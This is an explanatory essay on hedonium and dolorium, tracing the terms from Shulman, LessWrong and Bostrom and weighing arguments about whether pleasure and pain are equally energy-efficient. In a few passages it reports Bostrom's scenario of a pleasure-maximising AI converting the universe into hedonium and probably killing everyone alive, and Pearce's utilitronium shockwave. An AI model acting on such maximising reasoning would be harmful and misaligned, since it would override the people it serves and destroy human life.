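# Hedonium and Dolorium: The Best and Worst Ways to Fill the Universe, and What the Worst Case Means for Long-Run Planning

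## What hedonium and dolorium are

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. Dolorium is its counterpart for pain. Both are thought experiments in ethics, and people use them to mark the two ends of the scale when estimating how good or bad the far future could be. Nobody knows how to build either one. Both ideas also depend on computers being able to feel, and nobody knows whether they can.

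The paired definitions come from a short blog post by Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts from computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows, whatever it happens to compute. Hedonium is then computronium optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is computronium optimised for the most pain. Shulman writes H for the units of pleasure that one joule buys in hedonium and D for the units of pain that one joule buys in dolorium. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.) For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, the value of colonising the galaxy is then roughly

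(expected energy spent on hedonium × H) − (expected energy spent on dolorium × D)

This formula has no term for people because Shulman thinks that ordinary human and animal life, on Earth or on any number of Earth-like planets, would be too small to show up in the total.

### What the computer would run

Computronium originally meant something more specific than "the best possible computer". In 1991 the physicist Norman Margolus and the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli coined the phrase "programmable matter" for a machine they had designed, which Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, compares to an array of pixels. Margolus used "computronium" for the distant descendants of such machines. In a mailing-list post, Leitl (1998) quotes Margolus as expecting the most powerful general-purpose computers of the far future to be crystals of identical computing elements, with all the irregularity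 in the program rather than the hardware. Margolus wrote that if the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk would outdo all the computers then in the world combined. Later writers kept the idea of efficiency but no longer required the material to be a crystal.

A very good computer doesn't produce pleasure just by being a very good computer, so hedonium also needs a program. The fullest description of one comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2014), in the book *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It builds computronium and runs digital minds in states of euphoria, and then it starts to economise:

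- It simulates only the reward circuitry and leaves out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language.
- It simulates the minds coarsely, without the lower-level neuronal processes.
- It replaces computations that come up again and again with calls to a lookup table, i.e. a store of answers worked out in advance.
- It lets many minds share most of the machinery they run on.

Each of these raises the yield only if the leaner program still feels as good as the full one. Bostrom assumes it does, because the AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. But that definition might be wrong, and then the AI would fill the universe with something that feels nothing. How much can be stripped away without losing the feeling is an open question in the philosophy of mind. For example, it is unclear whether a system feels anything while it reads off a stored answer,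 or whether a thousand minds sharing one set of hardware have a thousand pleasures or only one. Someone who counts more of these cases as real pleasures will put H far higher than someone who counts fewer. The same goes for D, because every trick on the list would work as well for pain.

### Where the words came from

"Utilitronium" is the older term. It had an entry by June 2010 in the wiki of LessWrong (2010), an online forum about reasoning and AI, and the page's creator noted that the word appeared in some of the forum's comments. Contributors modelled the definition on computronium, with utility in place of computing power, so what counts as utilitronium depends on whose utility is meant. For a paperclip maximiser (a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips), utilitronium is paperclips. For a classical utilitarian, an early version suggested, it would most likely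 be computronium that simulates minds at the highest pleasure a mind can have, which is hedonium in all but name. A rewrite in July 2010 added that no uniform kind of matter would be best for more complex values, an early form of the later dispute about whether hedonium is an ideal at all.

"Orgasmium" was in use on the same wiki by January 2011. Contributors to LessWrong defined it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. One of them objected to treating it as a synonym for utilitronium, arguing that orgasmium has to be sentient and utilitronium does not. The entry is now titled "hedonium".

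The EA Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman's March 2012 post with introducing the word "hedonium". The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The post does seem to coin the term, since Shulman tells readers to "call" the two optimised kinds of computronium hedonium and dolorium, and explains the names using the words "hedonistic" and "dolorous".

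"Dolorium" comes from the Latin *dolor*, which has a broader meaning than the English word "pain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, Thomas Aquinas distinguished a narrow use of *dolor*, for bodily pain, from an inclusive one that also covers sorrow brought on by thought. The inclusive sense fits dolorium better because Shulman's definition doesn't restrict it to pain from injury. Dolorium would consist of despair if despair turned out to produce the most suffering per joule.

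Later writers have used these words loosely. Bostrom defines hedonium as matter arranged in the way that best generates pleasurable experience. He doesn't mention energy in the definition, and he brings up computronium only as a means that the AI might choose. On the EA Forum, hedonium is defined as an arrangement of all the universe's resources. Contributors there note that some people use "utilitronium" to mean the same thing, while others reserve it for whatever a moral theory treats as the ultimate good, such as satisfied preferences. These differences rarely matter, but comparing H with D requires a yield per joule, which only Shulman's definition includes.

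### The moral theory and the vocabulary of risk

In philosophy, hedonism is the view that pleasure is what is good and pain is what is bad. An egoistic hedonist tries to maximise their own pleasure. A hedonistic utilitarian, according to LessWrong's *Hedonism*, wants as much pleasure as possible across all sentient beings. In a commentary on Bostrom's book, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the formulation Bostrom uses: an action is right if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering.

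On this theory, it doesn't matter whose pleasure it is, when or where it happens, or what sort of body or machine it happens in. Every planet and every person is therefore potential raw material. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, discusses a passage in which Bostrom says that an AI acting on this theory might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone alive would probably die in the process, because a simulated human brain is not the most efficient way to make pleasure.

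The philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, reaches the same result by starting from utilitarianism. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) writes that a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, including humans and other animals. The "shockwave" is the spread of this process by self-copying probes. They would travel at close to the speed of light through the galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Pearce also notes that this remote prospect might matter to decisions now, because utilitarians generally don't give a pleasure less weight for coming later. A shockwave thousands of years away would therefore count for as much as an equally likely one tomorrow.

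The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one percent chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. If one outcome is enormously better or worse than the others, it can dominate the sum even at a very low probability. Nearly all of the arguments about hedonium and dolorium rely on such an outcome.

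Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Bostrom's broader term, existential risk, covers anything that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so a civilisation can survive an existential catastrophe. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017) treat the gravest suffering outcomes as worse than extinction. They also describe a milder class that many value systems would want to avoid, though less urgently than extinction, and ask which of these outcomes a superintelligent AI might prevent and which it might cause.

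A universe full of dolorium would be a realized s-risk. It would not count as extinction in any ordinary sense, because someone, or something they made, would have to exist to build it. Reducing the risk of extinction and reducing the risk of astronomical suffering are therefore separate projects, and they could in principle conflict.

### Why the extremes seem to swamp everything else

These numbers come from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper in which Bostrom tried to estimate how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He borrowed an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer, so one star could support the equivalent of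 10²⁵ brains, and the supercluster 10³⁸. Each century of delay therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

Since many readers won't accept that a simulated person is a person, he repeated the calculation for biological humans. If an average star supports ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and every second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. He also mentioned a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but declined to use it because it assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that.

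The difference between Bostrom's biological and simulated figures matters for hedonium, although he says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. The simulated figure is 10¹⁵ times the biological one, and that whole factor depends on the assumption that minds can run on computers. Without that assumption, the possible future population is still enormous, but it includes no hedonium or dolorium in Shulman's sense.

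Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritise safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, the phrase now usually refers to the loss from never expanding or from expanding badly, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from expanding late. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably do at least as well. Dolorium is the extreme case in which that assumption fails.

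Shulman keeps the scale of Bostrom's argument but counts energy instead of lives. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Shulman gives no figures, but by textbook figures the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Eight billion brains therefore use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, and the Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹⁵ (two million billion) times that.

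Counting animals as well as people, nervous systems still use only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so even if all of that light powered nervous systems, they would be using only that fraction of the output of one star.

Bostrom's computing estimates give nearly the same answer, since 10²⁵ brains per star is about 10¹⁵ times the present population. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he in effect assumes hardware about as energy-efficient as a brain. His estimates imply about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for a star-powered computer and about 5 × 10¹⁵ for a human brain. Shulman expects much more efficient hardware, which would widen the gap.

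If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilisation uses one percent of one star's output for hedonium, the expected power is 3.8 × 10²¹ watts, more than twenty billion times what all human brains use today. The same calculation for dolorium gives an equal amount of power, but its value is negative. So for someone who adds up pleasure and pain this way and agrees that the machines can feel, a possibility that most people would dismiss outweighs everything now alive.

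Shulman's second claim is that computronium devoted to other tasks would also matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. This claim has much less evidence behind it than the first. Suppose hedonium yields *k* times as much net pleasure per joule as the ordinary digital citizens of some future civilisation. Hedonium would then need only about 1/*k* of the energy those citizens use to match the net pleasure of all of them together. If *k* is a million, that is a negligible share of the civilisation's energy, but if *k* is three, hedonium is only a somewhat better use of energy, and what ordinary citizens' lives are like matters a great deal. Nobody has measured *k* or knows how to. It seems likely to be large, since so little of what a brain does has anything to do with pleasure, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

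### Total, intensity and yield

The *intensity* of a pleasure or pain is how strong it is at a given moment. The *total* is its intensity added up over time and over every mind that feels it. The *yield* is the total divided by the energy used to produce it. H and D are yields, so the definitions don't require hedonium to be one overwhelming ecstasy or dolorium to be one overwhelming agony.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose a mind needs 25 watts to run at all, plus watts equal to the square of its pleasure's intensity. A civilisation has 10,000 watts available.

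| Intensity of each pleasure | Watts per mind | Minds it can run | Total pleasure per second | Yield per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 384 | 384 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 125 | 80 | 800 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 250 | 40 | 600 | 0.06 |

Pleasures of intensity 5 produce the most pleasure overall, and more intense pleasures would lower the total. By Shulman's definition, hedonium would be the 200 fairly contented minds in the table. If each extra degree of intensity took the same additional power as the last, the fixed 25 watts would make it best to run a few minds at the highest intensity they could reach.

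In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) explores the first possibility by considering self-replicating robots that turn planets into hedonium. He argues that if the resources needed for better experiences rise steeply enough, the robots would do more good by filling the universe with mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet. If time is limited, however, spreading through space brings diminishing returns, and the robots do better to raise the quality of the planets they have.

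Shulman seems to picture something intense. He writes of pleasure or pain "set to maximum", and warns that human experience is a poor guide to how strong either could get. He may be right, but that depends on how many resources intense experience requires, which nobody knows. The uncertainty matters more for dolorium. Some people think that one agony is worse than any number of headaches. If mild pain turned out to require the fewest resources, dolorium would be made of headaches, and on this view it would be far from the worst thing a civilisation could build.

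The total may also depend on how long experiences feel. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes that minds running on computers might live through far more felt time than a human does in the same clock time, so a few seconds of pain could be more like hours or days for us. His *Welfare and felt duration* starts from the intuition that longer-feeling experiences make more difference to how well a life goes, even when the intensity and clock time are the same. If that intuition holds, speeding up a mind could be another way to raise H or D, provided that the extra felt time took fewer resources than the same amount of felt time in a slower mind.

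Comparing H with D requires a common unit for pleasure and pain, and the choice of unit can easily include a moral view. Some people define a unit of pain as the amount that one unit of pleasure would make up for, so their measurement already assumes a view about how the two trade off. Shulman tries to separate how much pain a joule can produce from how much that pain matters. He expects H and D to be equal in how much pleasure or pain a joule can produce, leaving aside how much each matters.

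## The view that the two extremes are equal and opposite

If Shulman is right that H and D are equal, his formula for the value of colonising the galaxy simplifies to

H × (expected energy spent on hedonium − expected energy spent on dolorium)

and whether the future is good depends only on which substance gets more energy. Suppose a civilisation will, in expectation, spend 2 percent of its energy on hedonium and 1 percent on dolorium. The pain cancels half of the pleasure, and the result is as good as spending 1 percent on hedonium and nothing on dolorium.

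Shulman is therefore optimistic in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* A hedonistic utilitarian only needs the expected quantity of hedonium to be moderately larger than that of dolorium, and Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could produce that difference. Selfishness might also produce it, if some agents who want pleasure for themselves turn into hedonium or split off copies that do.

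If H and D differ, the future is good when

(expected energy spent on hedonium) ÷ (expected energy spent on dolorium) > D ÷ H

In the example, the left side is 2. The future would still be good if dolorium were one and a half times as efficient as hedonium, but bad if it were three times as efficient. So the argument still holds if H = D is somewhat wrong, and the more lopsided the spending is, the larger the error can be.

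### Why pain seems stronger in animals

Most people would probably guess that the worst pain they could feel is stronger than the best pleasure. Shulman accepts that this may be true of humans. He explains that the pleasure of an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury because an animal that dies loses all of its future offspring, while a single mating gains it far less. Pleasure and pain steer animals towards reproducing, and their strengths reflect what was at stake for our ancestors. Shulman calls this steering a "control problem". Someone who builds hedonium doesn't need to solve it, because hedonium doesn't have to avoid predators or find a mate.

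Without the evolutionary argument, Shulman sees no reason for a difference between pleasure and pain. A feeling may have to be open to conscious reflection, or connect with memory and decisions, to count as pleasure or pain, but either requirement would apply equally to both.

Recent psychology gives this view some indirect support. In *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026) put into mathematical form two explanations of why people spend more mental effort on bad things than on good ones. One is that bad things matter more for survival, because an animal has to survive every day and no good day makes up for a fatal one. The other is that bad things stand out because they are rarer and more varied, so the effect should disappear in an environment where they don't stand out. A sealed block of hedonium has no daily struggle to survive and no environment full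 of rare dangers, so neither explanation gives a reason for pain to dominate there. The support is indirect because the model is about mental effort, not how strongly something feels. Good things also have the advantage in some tasks, e.g. people classify them faster.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who defends suffering-focused ethics, points out in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that a highly competitive future might favour minds driven by intense suffering, as evolution did in the past. That is a good reason to worry about the ordinary digital minds of such a future, but it doesn't bear on H or D, which are the yields of matter that somebody has optimised solely for feeling.

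Shulman calls H = D his "default expectation". He may mean that the two yields are the same, or only that nobody has any reason to expect one to be higher. On the second reading, D could be ten times H, but H is equally likely to be ten times D, and on average they are equal. This weaker claim is easier to defend and supports his argument nearly as well, provided that the yields don't also affect which substance people build.

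However, even the claim of ignorance depends on a common unit for pleasure and pain, because the averaging doesn't work without one. It is far from clear that such a unit exists. Suppose the two tenfold cases are the only possibilities. Someone who measures in multiples of H finds that D is either 10 or 0.1, which averages to about 5, and concludes that dolorium is the bigger concern. Someone who measures in multiples of D gets the same average for hedonium and concludes the opposite.

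### Whether pain is easier to make

The writer Gwern objected to H = D in the comments on Shulman's post. He argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and asked why anyone would expect as many mental states to be pleasurable as painful. He added that pleasure seems hard to induce in a brain, while stimulating the peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain.

Shulman replied that he had already dealt with arguments of this sort. Gwern answered that his point was about thermodynamics and didn't rely on evolution. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and a high-entropy state is one that many different arrangements of matter could produce. If pain goes with high entropy and pleasure with low entropy, pleasure will always take more resources to create and maintain than pain.

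Shulman answered that evolution created the link between pain and disorder. A body that works well is in a more orderly state than a damaged one, and natural selection attached pain to damage, but a designer doesn't have to do the same. He said much the same about the nerves. Severe pressure or heat is easy to detect at one spot on the body, and detecting it is useful, so selection favoured a fairly direct connection from certain nerves to pain. It's harder to identify what is good for an animal, so the connections to pleasure are less direct.

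Gwern's observation is about which conditions are good for a living body. Freyer and colleagues discuss a similar idea from psychology, the "range principle", which holds that life is possible only within a narrow range of conditions, so an animal can be either too cold or too hot. But this range describes the world around the animal, so it doesn't follow that computations that feel good are rarer than those that feel bad.

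Even if pleasant states are rarer than painful ones, this may not matter much, because dolorium would be about as special an arrangement as hedonium, not just any painful state. Gwern's argument is a better reason to expect pain to turn up by accident.

Picking out a rare state also takes little energy. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ painful programs for every pleasurable one. Singling out a pleasurable program then takes 1,000 extra bits. The textbook lower limit on the energy needed to erase that many bits at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Real machines use far more, and correcting errors takes energy continuously, but dolorium would need its errors corrected too.

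A later comment on the post asked whether the minds are cut off from the world. If a mind has goals about the outside universe and receives true information about it, satisfying that mind means arranging the universe to suit those goals, and any goals that people would care about require an orderly universe. This is a problem for utilitronium on a theory that values satisfied preferences. Shulman's hedonium only has to feel good, so it can be as isolated as its builder likes.

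H and D count only the energy that finished hardware uses while it runs. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out that somebody also has to make the hardware and write the software, and that this could take fewer resources or less effort for pain than for pleasure, even if H = D.

For a civilisation that converts whole galaxies, the energy used in construction hardly matters. If building a machine takes as much energy as running it for a year, and the machine runs for a million years, leaving out construction changes the yield by one part in a million. The difficulty of the design matters more. If it took a decade to work out how to make dolorium and a thousand years to work out how to make hedonium, there might be a lot of dolorium before there was any hedonium. This would change how much of each substance to expect, but H and D could still be equal.

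### Whether pleasure has a ceiling

Vinding asks what justifies the words "by symmetry" in Shulman's post, since many philosophers have denied that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. Some of them think that people act mostly to get rid of cravings and needs. On this view, the desire for food and the desire to escape a fire are both unpleasant, though one may be much stronger, and satisfying either leaves a person more at ease. Someone who had satisfied every need would be perfectly content, and there may be nothing better than that. Epicurus and his followers similarly called the complete absence of pain the limit of pleasure.

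If this is right, H = D is badly wrong. A perfectly untroubled mind would be at zero and nothing could be above zero, so H would be zero. The hedonium term in Shulman's formula would then be zero, and no amount of hedonium could make up for any dolorium.

Evidence from the brain counts against the strict version of this view. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Adam Shriver notes that imaging studies have found sixteen brain regions active during both pleasure and pain. Imaging doesn't show which regions are needed for either feeling, so this overlap doesn't establish that they share a single system. Shriver finds that brain damage and direct stimulation can affect pleasure and pain differently. Patients with damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Stimulating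 certain "hotspots" makes pleasure stronger, and damage to one of them, the ventral pallidum, seems to take away the ability to feel pleasure.

If brain damage can leave someone with neither pain nor pleasure, then pleasure can't just be the absence of pain. A defender of the ceiling could reply that these patients still have faint cravings that pleasure would normally relieve, and it's hard to see how evidence from brain lesions could rule this out. But the reply is less plausible because it has to assume cravings that nobody reports.

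Shriver's evidence also counts against Shulman's view. If pleasure and pain depend on different brain mechanisms, it is less obvious that producing them would take the same resources. Shulman can answer that brains are only one way to produce feelings and that a designer could use a more symmetrical one. He may be right, but nobody has seen such a design, so its symmetry is a guess.

In the comments, Shulman suggests that people give pain greater weight partly because they have never felt pleasures as strong as hedonium's. Vinding replies that most people haven't felt the worst suffering either, and it isn't clear which extreme they have come closer to. If the Epicureans are right, an ordinary calm afternoon is close to the best possible experience and very far from the worst.

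Vinding also cites people who have had unusual amounts of pleasure and still don't believe in the symmetry. For example, the meditator Roger Thisdell reports many kinds of intense bliss, some from meditation and some from drugs, and denies that pleasure exists as a positive. This is weak evidence, because other people have reached the opposite view after experiencing bliss, and nobody in either group has felt anything like hedonium.

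Each side can also accuse the other of bias. Shulman thinks evolution has made people overrate pain. Vinding uses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of an "existence bias", a deep drive to keep living almost no matter what. This drive would make people want to believe that pleasure can make up for pain, because otherwise they might find it hard to justify going on. Vinding also suspects that people are so used to positive and negative numbers that they assign them to feelings without checking whether they fit. Nobody has measured how strong either bias is, so these arguments should probably make people less confident without shifting their views far in either direction.

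### Whether pleasure and pain share a scale

Knutsson thinks that H = D may be too unclear to be true or false. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. If a unit of fear is a "fearon" and a unit of pride is a "pridon", the question is whether a joule produces as many fearons as pridons. Nobody can answer that, because nobody knows what one fearon or one pridon is, and more energy research wouldn't supply the definitions. He isn't sure that pleasure and pain are exactly like this, but he thinks that people who subtract one from the other should explain what they are subtracting.

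One reply is that pleasure and pain are more closely related than fear and pride. People often describe an experience as going from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant, as when someone keeps eating bread after they are full. Nothing similar connects fear to pride. But the pleasures of eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story don't seem to share any one sensation, and neither do the pains of grief and a bee sting. If there is no common quality, it is hard to see what a scale from pleasure to pain would measure.

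The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, answers this with a comparison to sound, which he takes from Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song have little in common, but each has a volume. Loudness is a dimension along which all sounds vary, not a separate kind of sound that accompanies them. Moen thinks pleasure and pain are the two sides of a dimension like this, with a zero point in the middle.

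He prefers this to the idea that the mind adds up everything a person senses into one level of pleasure or pain. He suggests eating a chocolate bar while pinching a finger. If both feelings are mild, it is possible to notice the pleasure and the pain at once, in different places. A single overall level couldn't account for that, but two sensations can each have their own position on the dimension, just as two sounds can each have their own volume.

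If Moen is right, it makes sense to compare hedonium with dolorium, and the fearon problem is less serious. But being on one scale doesn't make the two ends equal. Hot and cold are on a single temperature scale, for example, but in Celsius it stops at about −273 degrees and goes up to many millions. Cooling something by 100 degrees also takes a different amount of energy from heating it by 100 degrees. Pleasure and pain could likewise differ in how far they go or in how many resources they take to produce. Moen doesn't try to settle this. He says a full defence of his view would have to explain what mechanism gives each experience its position on the scale, and he leaves that for another paper.

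### What could serve as a unit

Even on a shared scale, somebody has to decide what amount of pain equals a given amount of pleasure. Plenty of evidence suggests that bad feelings affect people more than good ones. Shriver describes a study in which the psychologist Randy Larsen had people record their feelings and the day's events for 56 days, while other raters judged how good or bad those events would be for an average person. On days when good and bad events were about evenly matched, people reported more negative feeling than positive.

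Shriver takes seriously the philosopher James Griffin's reply to this kind of evidence. If it takes three units of pleasure to balance one unit of pain, perhaps what looked like three units of pleasure was really one, and the scale needs adjusting. Shriver objects that this adjustment needs independent evidence about how the two scales relate. Without such evidence, anyone can make H equal to D, or to anything else, by relabelling the units. There are at least four ways to try to set the units.

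Shulman mentions how agents judge and act in choice problems. If someone would accept an hour of a certain pain in exchange for an hour of a certain pleasure, the two count as equal. One problem is that the available data come from humans and other animals, so they reflect the evolutionary skew that Shulman wants to leave out. Knutsson says he can't see how such data would support H = D, and asks Shulman to explain.

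Asking the artificial minds themselves would be no easier. A designer could make the minds in hedonium willing to accept any later pain for one more second of bliss, and the minds in dolorium certain that nothing could ever compensate them. Vinding raises this kind of conflict in discussing Shulman's remark that great pleasures and great pains could be "satisfying on balance". If some of the minds reject trading pain for pleasure, someone has to decide whose judgment counts, and studying the machines more closely won't settle that.

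The choice of units also easily becomes a moral judgment. Suppose two people agree on every fact about two machines, one making pleasure and the other pain. The first person thinks an hour of each machine's output cancels out, while the second would want ten hours of pleasure to make up for one hour of pain. If we define a unit of pain as the amount that one unit of pleasure makes up for, then H = D for the first person and D = 10H for the second.

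This makes the argument circular. H = D is supposed to help show that equal quantities of hedonium and dolorium cancel out, but if the unit is based on moral indifference, nobody can say whether H = D until they have decided whether the two cancel out. The second person might also count the same thing twice, by putting the factor of ten into D and then multiplying by ten again because pain matters more. Shulman avoids this by keeping yield separate from moral weight, but he then needs a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's moral views.

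A unit could be the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that someone can detect. Psychologists measure loudness and brightness in a similar way. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, use the idea in a thought experiment. A person starts at neutral, pain is added in tiny amounts, and each change the person notices counts as one step. Repeating this for pleasure gives a second count, and neither count requires asking for anyone's moral views.

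However, it doesn't show that a step of pleasure is the same size as a step of pain, and steps of the same kind may not be equal either. Suppose people notice a pain getting worse only when it grows by 10 percent. It then takes about 48 steps to go from intensity 1 to intensity 100, and another 48 to reach 10,000. Counting steps makes the pain at 10,000 only twice as large as the pain at 100, although it is a hundred times as intense.

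Knutsson doubts that the unit makes sense for future hardware. It's already unclear what a just-noticeable difference in pain would be for a fish. A machine optimised to produce as many of these differences as possible might become very good at telling slight discomforts apart without ever suffering much. He thinks some people would feel that this was cheating. H and D might well be equal in just-noticeable differences, but that would be the wrong way to compare them.

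**Neuron counts.** Shulman also mentions the number of "neuron-equivalents". If an equal number of neurons always gave an equal amount of feeling, H = D would follow almost automatically, because a joule runs about as many simulated neurons whether they produce pleasure or pain. But that assumption is most of what needs proving. Knutsson points out that researchers would have to know what a unit of pleasure is before they could find out how many neurons it takes. If they instead define the unit as a certain number of neurons, a mild ache in a large network can count for more than agony in a small one.

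**Strength of desire.** In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2006) argues that a sensation is pleasant when the person feeling it wants to be feeling it at that moment, for its own sake. It is unpleasant when the person wants, in the same way, not to be feeling it. Being averse to something is just desiring that it not happen, so strength of desire can measure both pleasantness and unpleasantness.

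Heathwood's account is probably the theory that best supports Shulman's view. On this account, hedonium wants its sensations to occur and dolorium wants them not to, so the two programs could be nearly identical except for a "not". It's hard to see why adding a "not" would use more or less energy. Strong aversions might still need different machinery from strong desires, so this isn't a proof, but it gives "by symmetry" a definite meaning, which it otherwise lacks.

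The main objection is that the theory seems to get the explanation backwards. Moen says that people want pancakes because pancakes taste good, but that Heathwood's kind of theory implies they taste good because people want them. Heathwood accepts that this is less intuitive but thinks the theory is worth accepting anyway. He says it isn't absurd to conclude that Zoe wouldn't have found the taste of a peach pleasant if she hadn't wanted to be tasting it.

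There is also evidence that people and animals can want something more without liking it more. Shriver describes an experiment in which people preferred solutions with small doses of morphine to salt water, though they reported no extra pleasure from the morphine. In another, amphetamines made rats press a lever frantically for sugar they didn't seem to enjoy any more than before. He argues that suffering is different because nobody can suffer without some desire for it to stop. If so, strength of desire might measure suffering fairly well but pleasure poorly. Heathwood could reply that by desire he means favouring a sensation while it lasts, which is different from working to get a drug. Shriver says the neuroscience is at an early stage and might prove him wrong.

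### How widely intensities vary

Researchers can use surveys to test whether ordinary experience covers a narrow or a wide range of intensity, though surveys can't measure hedonium. Many happiness surveys use a scale from 0 to 10, and analysts often treat 10 as only ten times as intense as 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose instead that the strongest pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that very intense experiences are too common for researchers to ignore.

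They tested this in a small pilot survey that ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. Each person named their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, along with the runners-up, and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. Then they said in their own words how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The survey drew 110 responses. The researchers threw out 13 that looked like bots or jokes, which left 97, and then removed unclear or inconsistent answers about the ratio. The remaining answers looked like this:

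| How many times as intense the top experience was as the second | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 77 | 77 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Range of the middle half | 1.5 to 5.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Highest | 50 | 99 |

If someone's top experience is twice as intense as the next, only six or seven such doublings cover a hundredfold range. People also seemed to run out of room at the top of the slider, since more than 85 percent described a bigger gap between their top two experiences than their ratings implied. In simulations, the answers about pleasure fitted a distribution with many extreme values better than a bell curve, though the researchers compared only these two shapes.

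The survey was small, relied on memory, and asked people to use numbers in an unusual way. Of the 77 people with usable answers about pain, 12 gave their second most painful experience a higher slider rating than their most painful one, and 13 did the same for pleasure. People may also exaggerate, and bad memories tend to fade faster than good ones. The researchers call their support for the hypothesis tentative and recommend a larger survey.

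They also cite scales from people who know a lot about pain. On Schmidt's index of insect stings, one harvester ant sting is as bad as ten honey bee stings, and one bullet ant sting is as bad as ten harvester ant stings. The index is one man's judgment and covers only pain.

If experience does vary this much, that supports Shulman's warning against judging the extremes from everyday life. But the survey can't show whether the extremes are equal. The medians for pleasure and pain are identical, but each ratio compares a pain with a pain or a pleasure with a pleasure. If every pain in the survey had been ten times as intense, none of the ratios would have changed. The researchers did ask which was more intense, each person's worst pain or their greatest pleasure, but they leave differences between pleasure and pain to a larger study. They also left out five pain ratios and one pleasure ratio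 of a hundred or more. That might hint that pain reaches greater extremes than pleasure, but six people are far too few to tell.

### What could settle it

A larger survey would still only cover human feelings. Working out H and D would require a theory of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, precise enough to apply to a machine. The theory would first have to explain the human evidence, such as why some patients feel pain that doesn't bother them. Researchers could then use it to ask how intense each kind of feeling can get and what resources it takes to produce.

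One candidate shows how much could depend on the details. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (2013) starts from the idea that living things try to keep down a quantity called free energy, which is roughly how badly their internal model of the world fits what they sense. It defines how good or bad a state is by how fast free energy is changing:

valence = −(rate of change of free energy)

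So things feel good while free energy is falling and bad while it is rising. If valence measures the amount of pleasure or pain, the total over any period is the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. For example, if free energy falls from 10 to 2, the mind feels 8 units of pleasure. Before it can feel that pleasure again, its free energy has to rise back to 10, which produces 8 units of pain.

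On this theory, a mind could not stay in bliss. If free energy has a lowest possible value, the pleasure stops once the mind reaches it. If there is no highest value, the pain could last much longer, and D might be far larger than H. A designer might avoid this by deleting each mind when it reaches the lowest value and starting a new one at a high value, and H could then be as high as D. Whether that would work depends on what the theory implies about minds that start and stop, but its definition was meant for living things that adapt to their surroundings. The definition also applies separately to each level of the brain's model of the world, so a mind could be doing well at one level and badly at another, with no obvious way to add them up.

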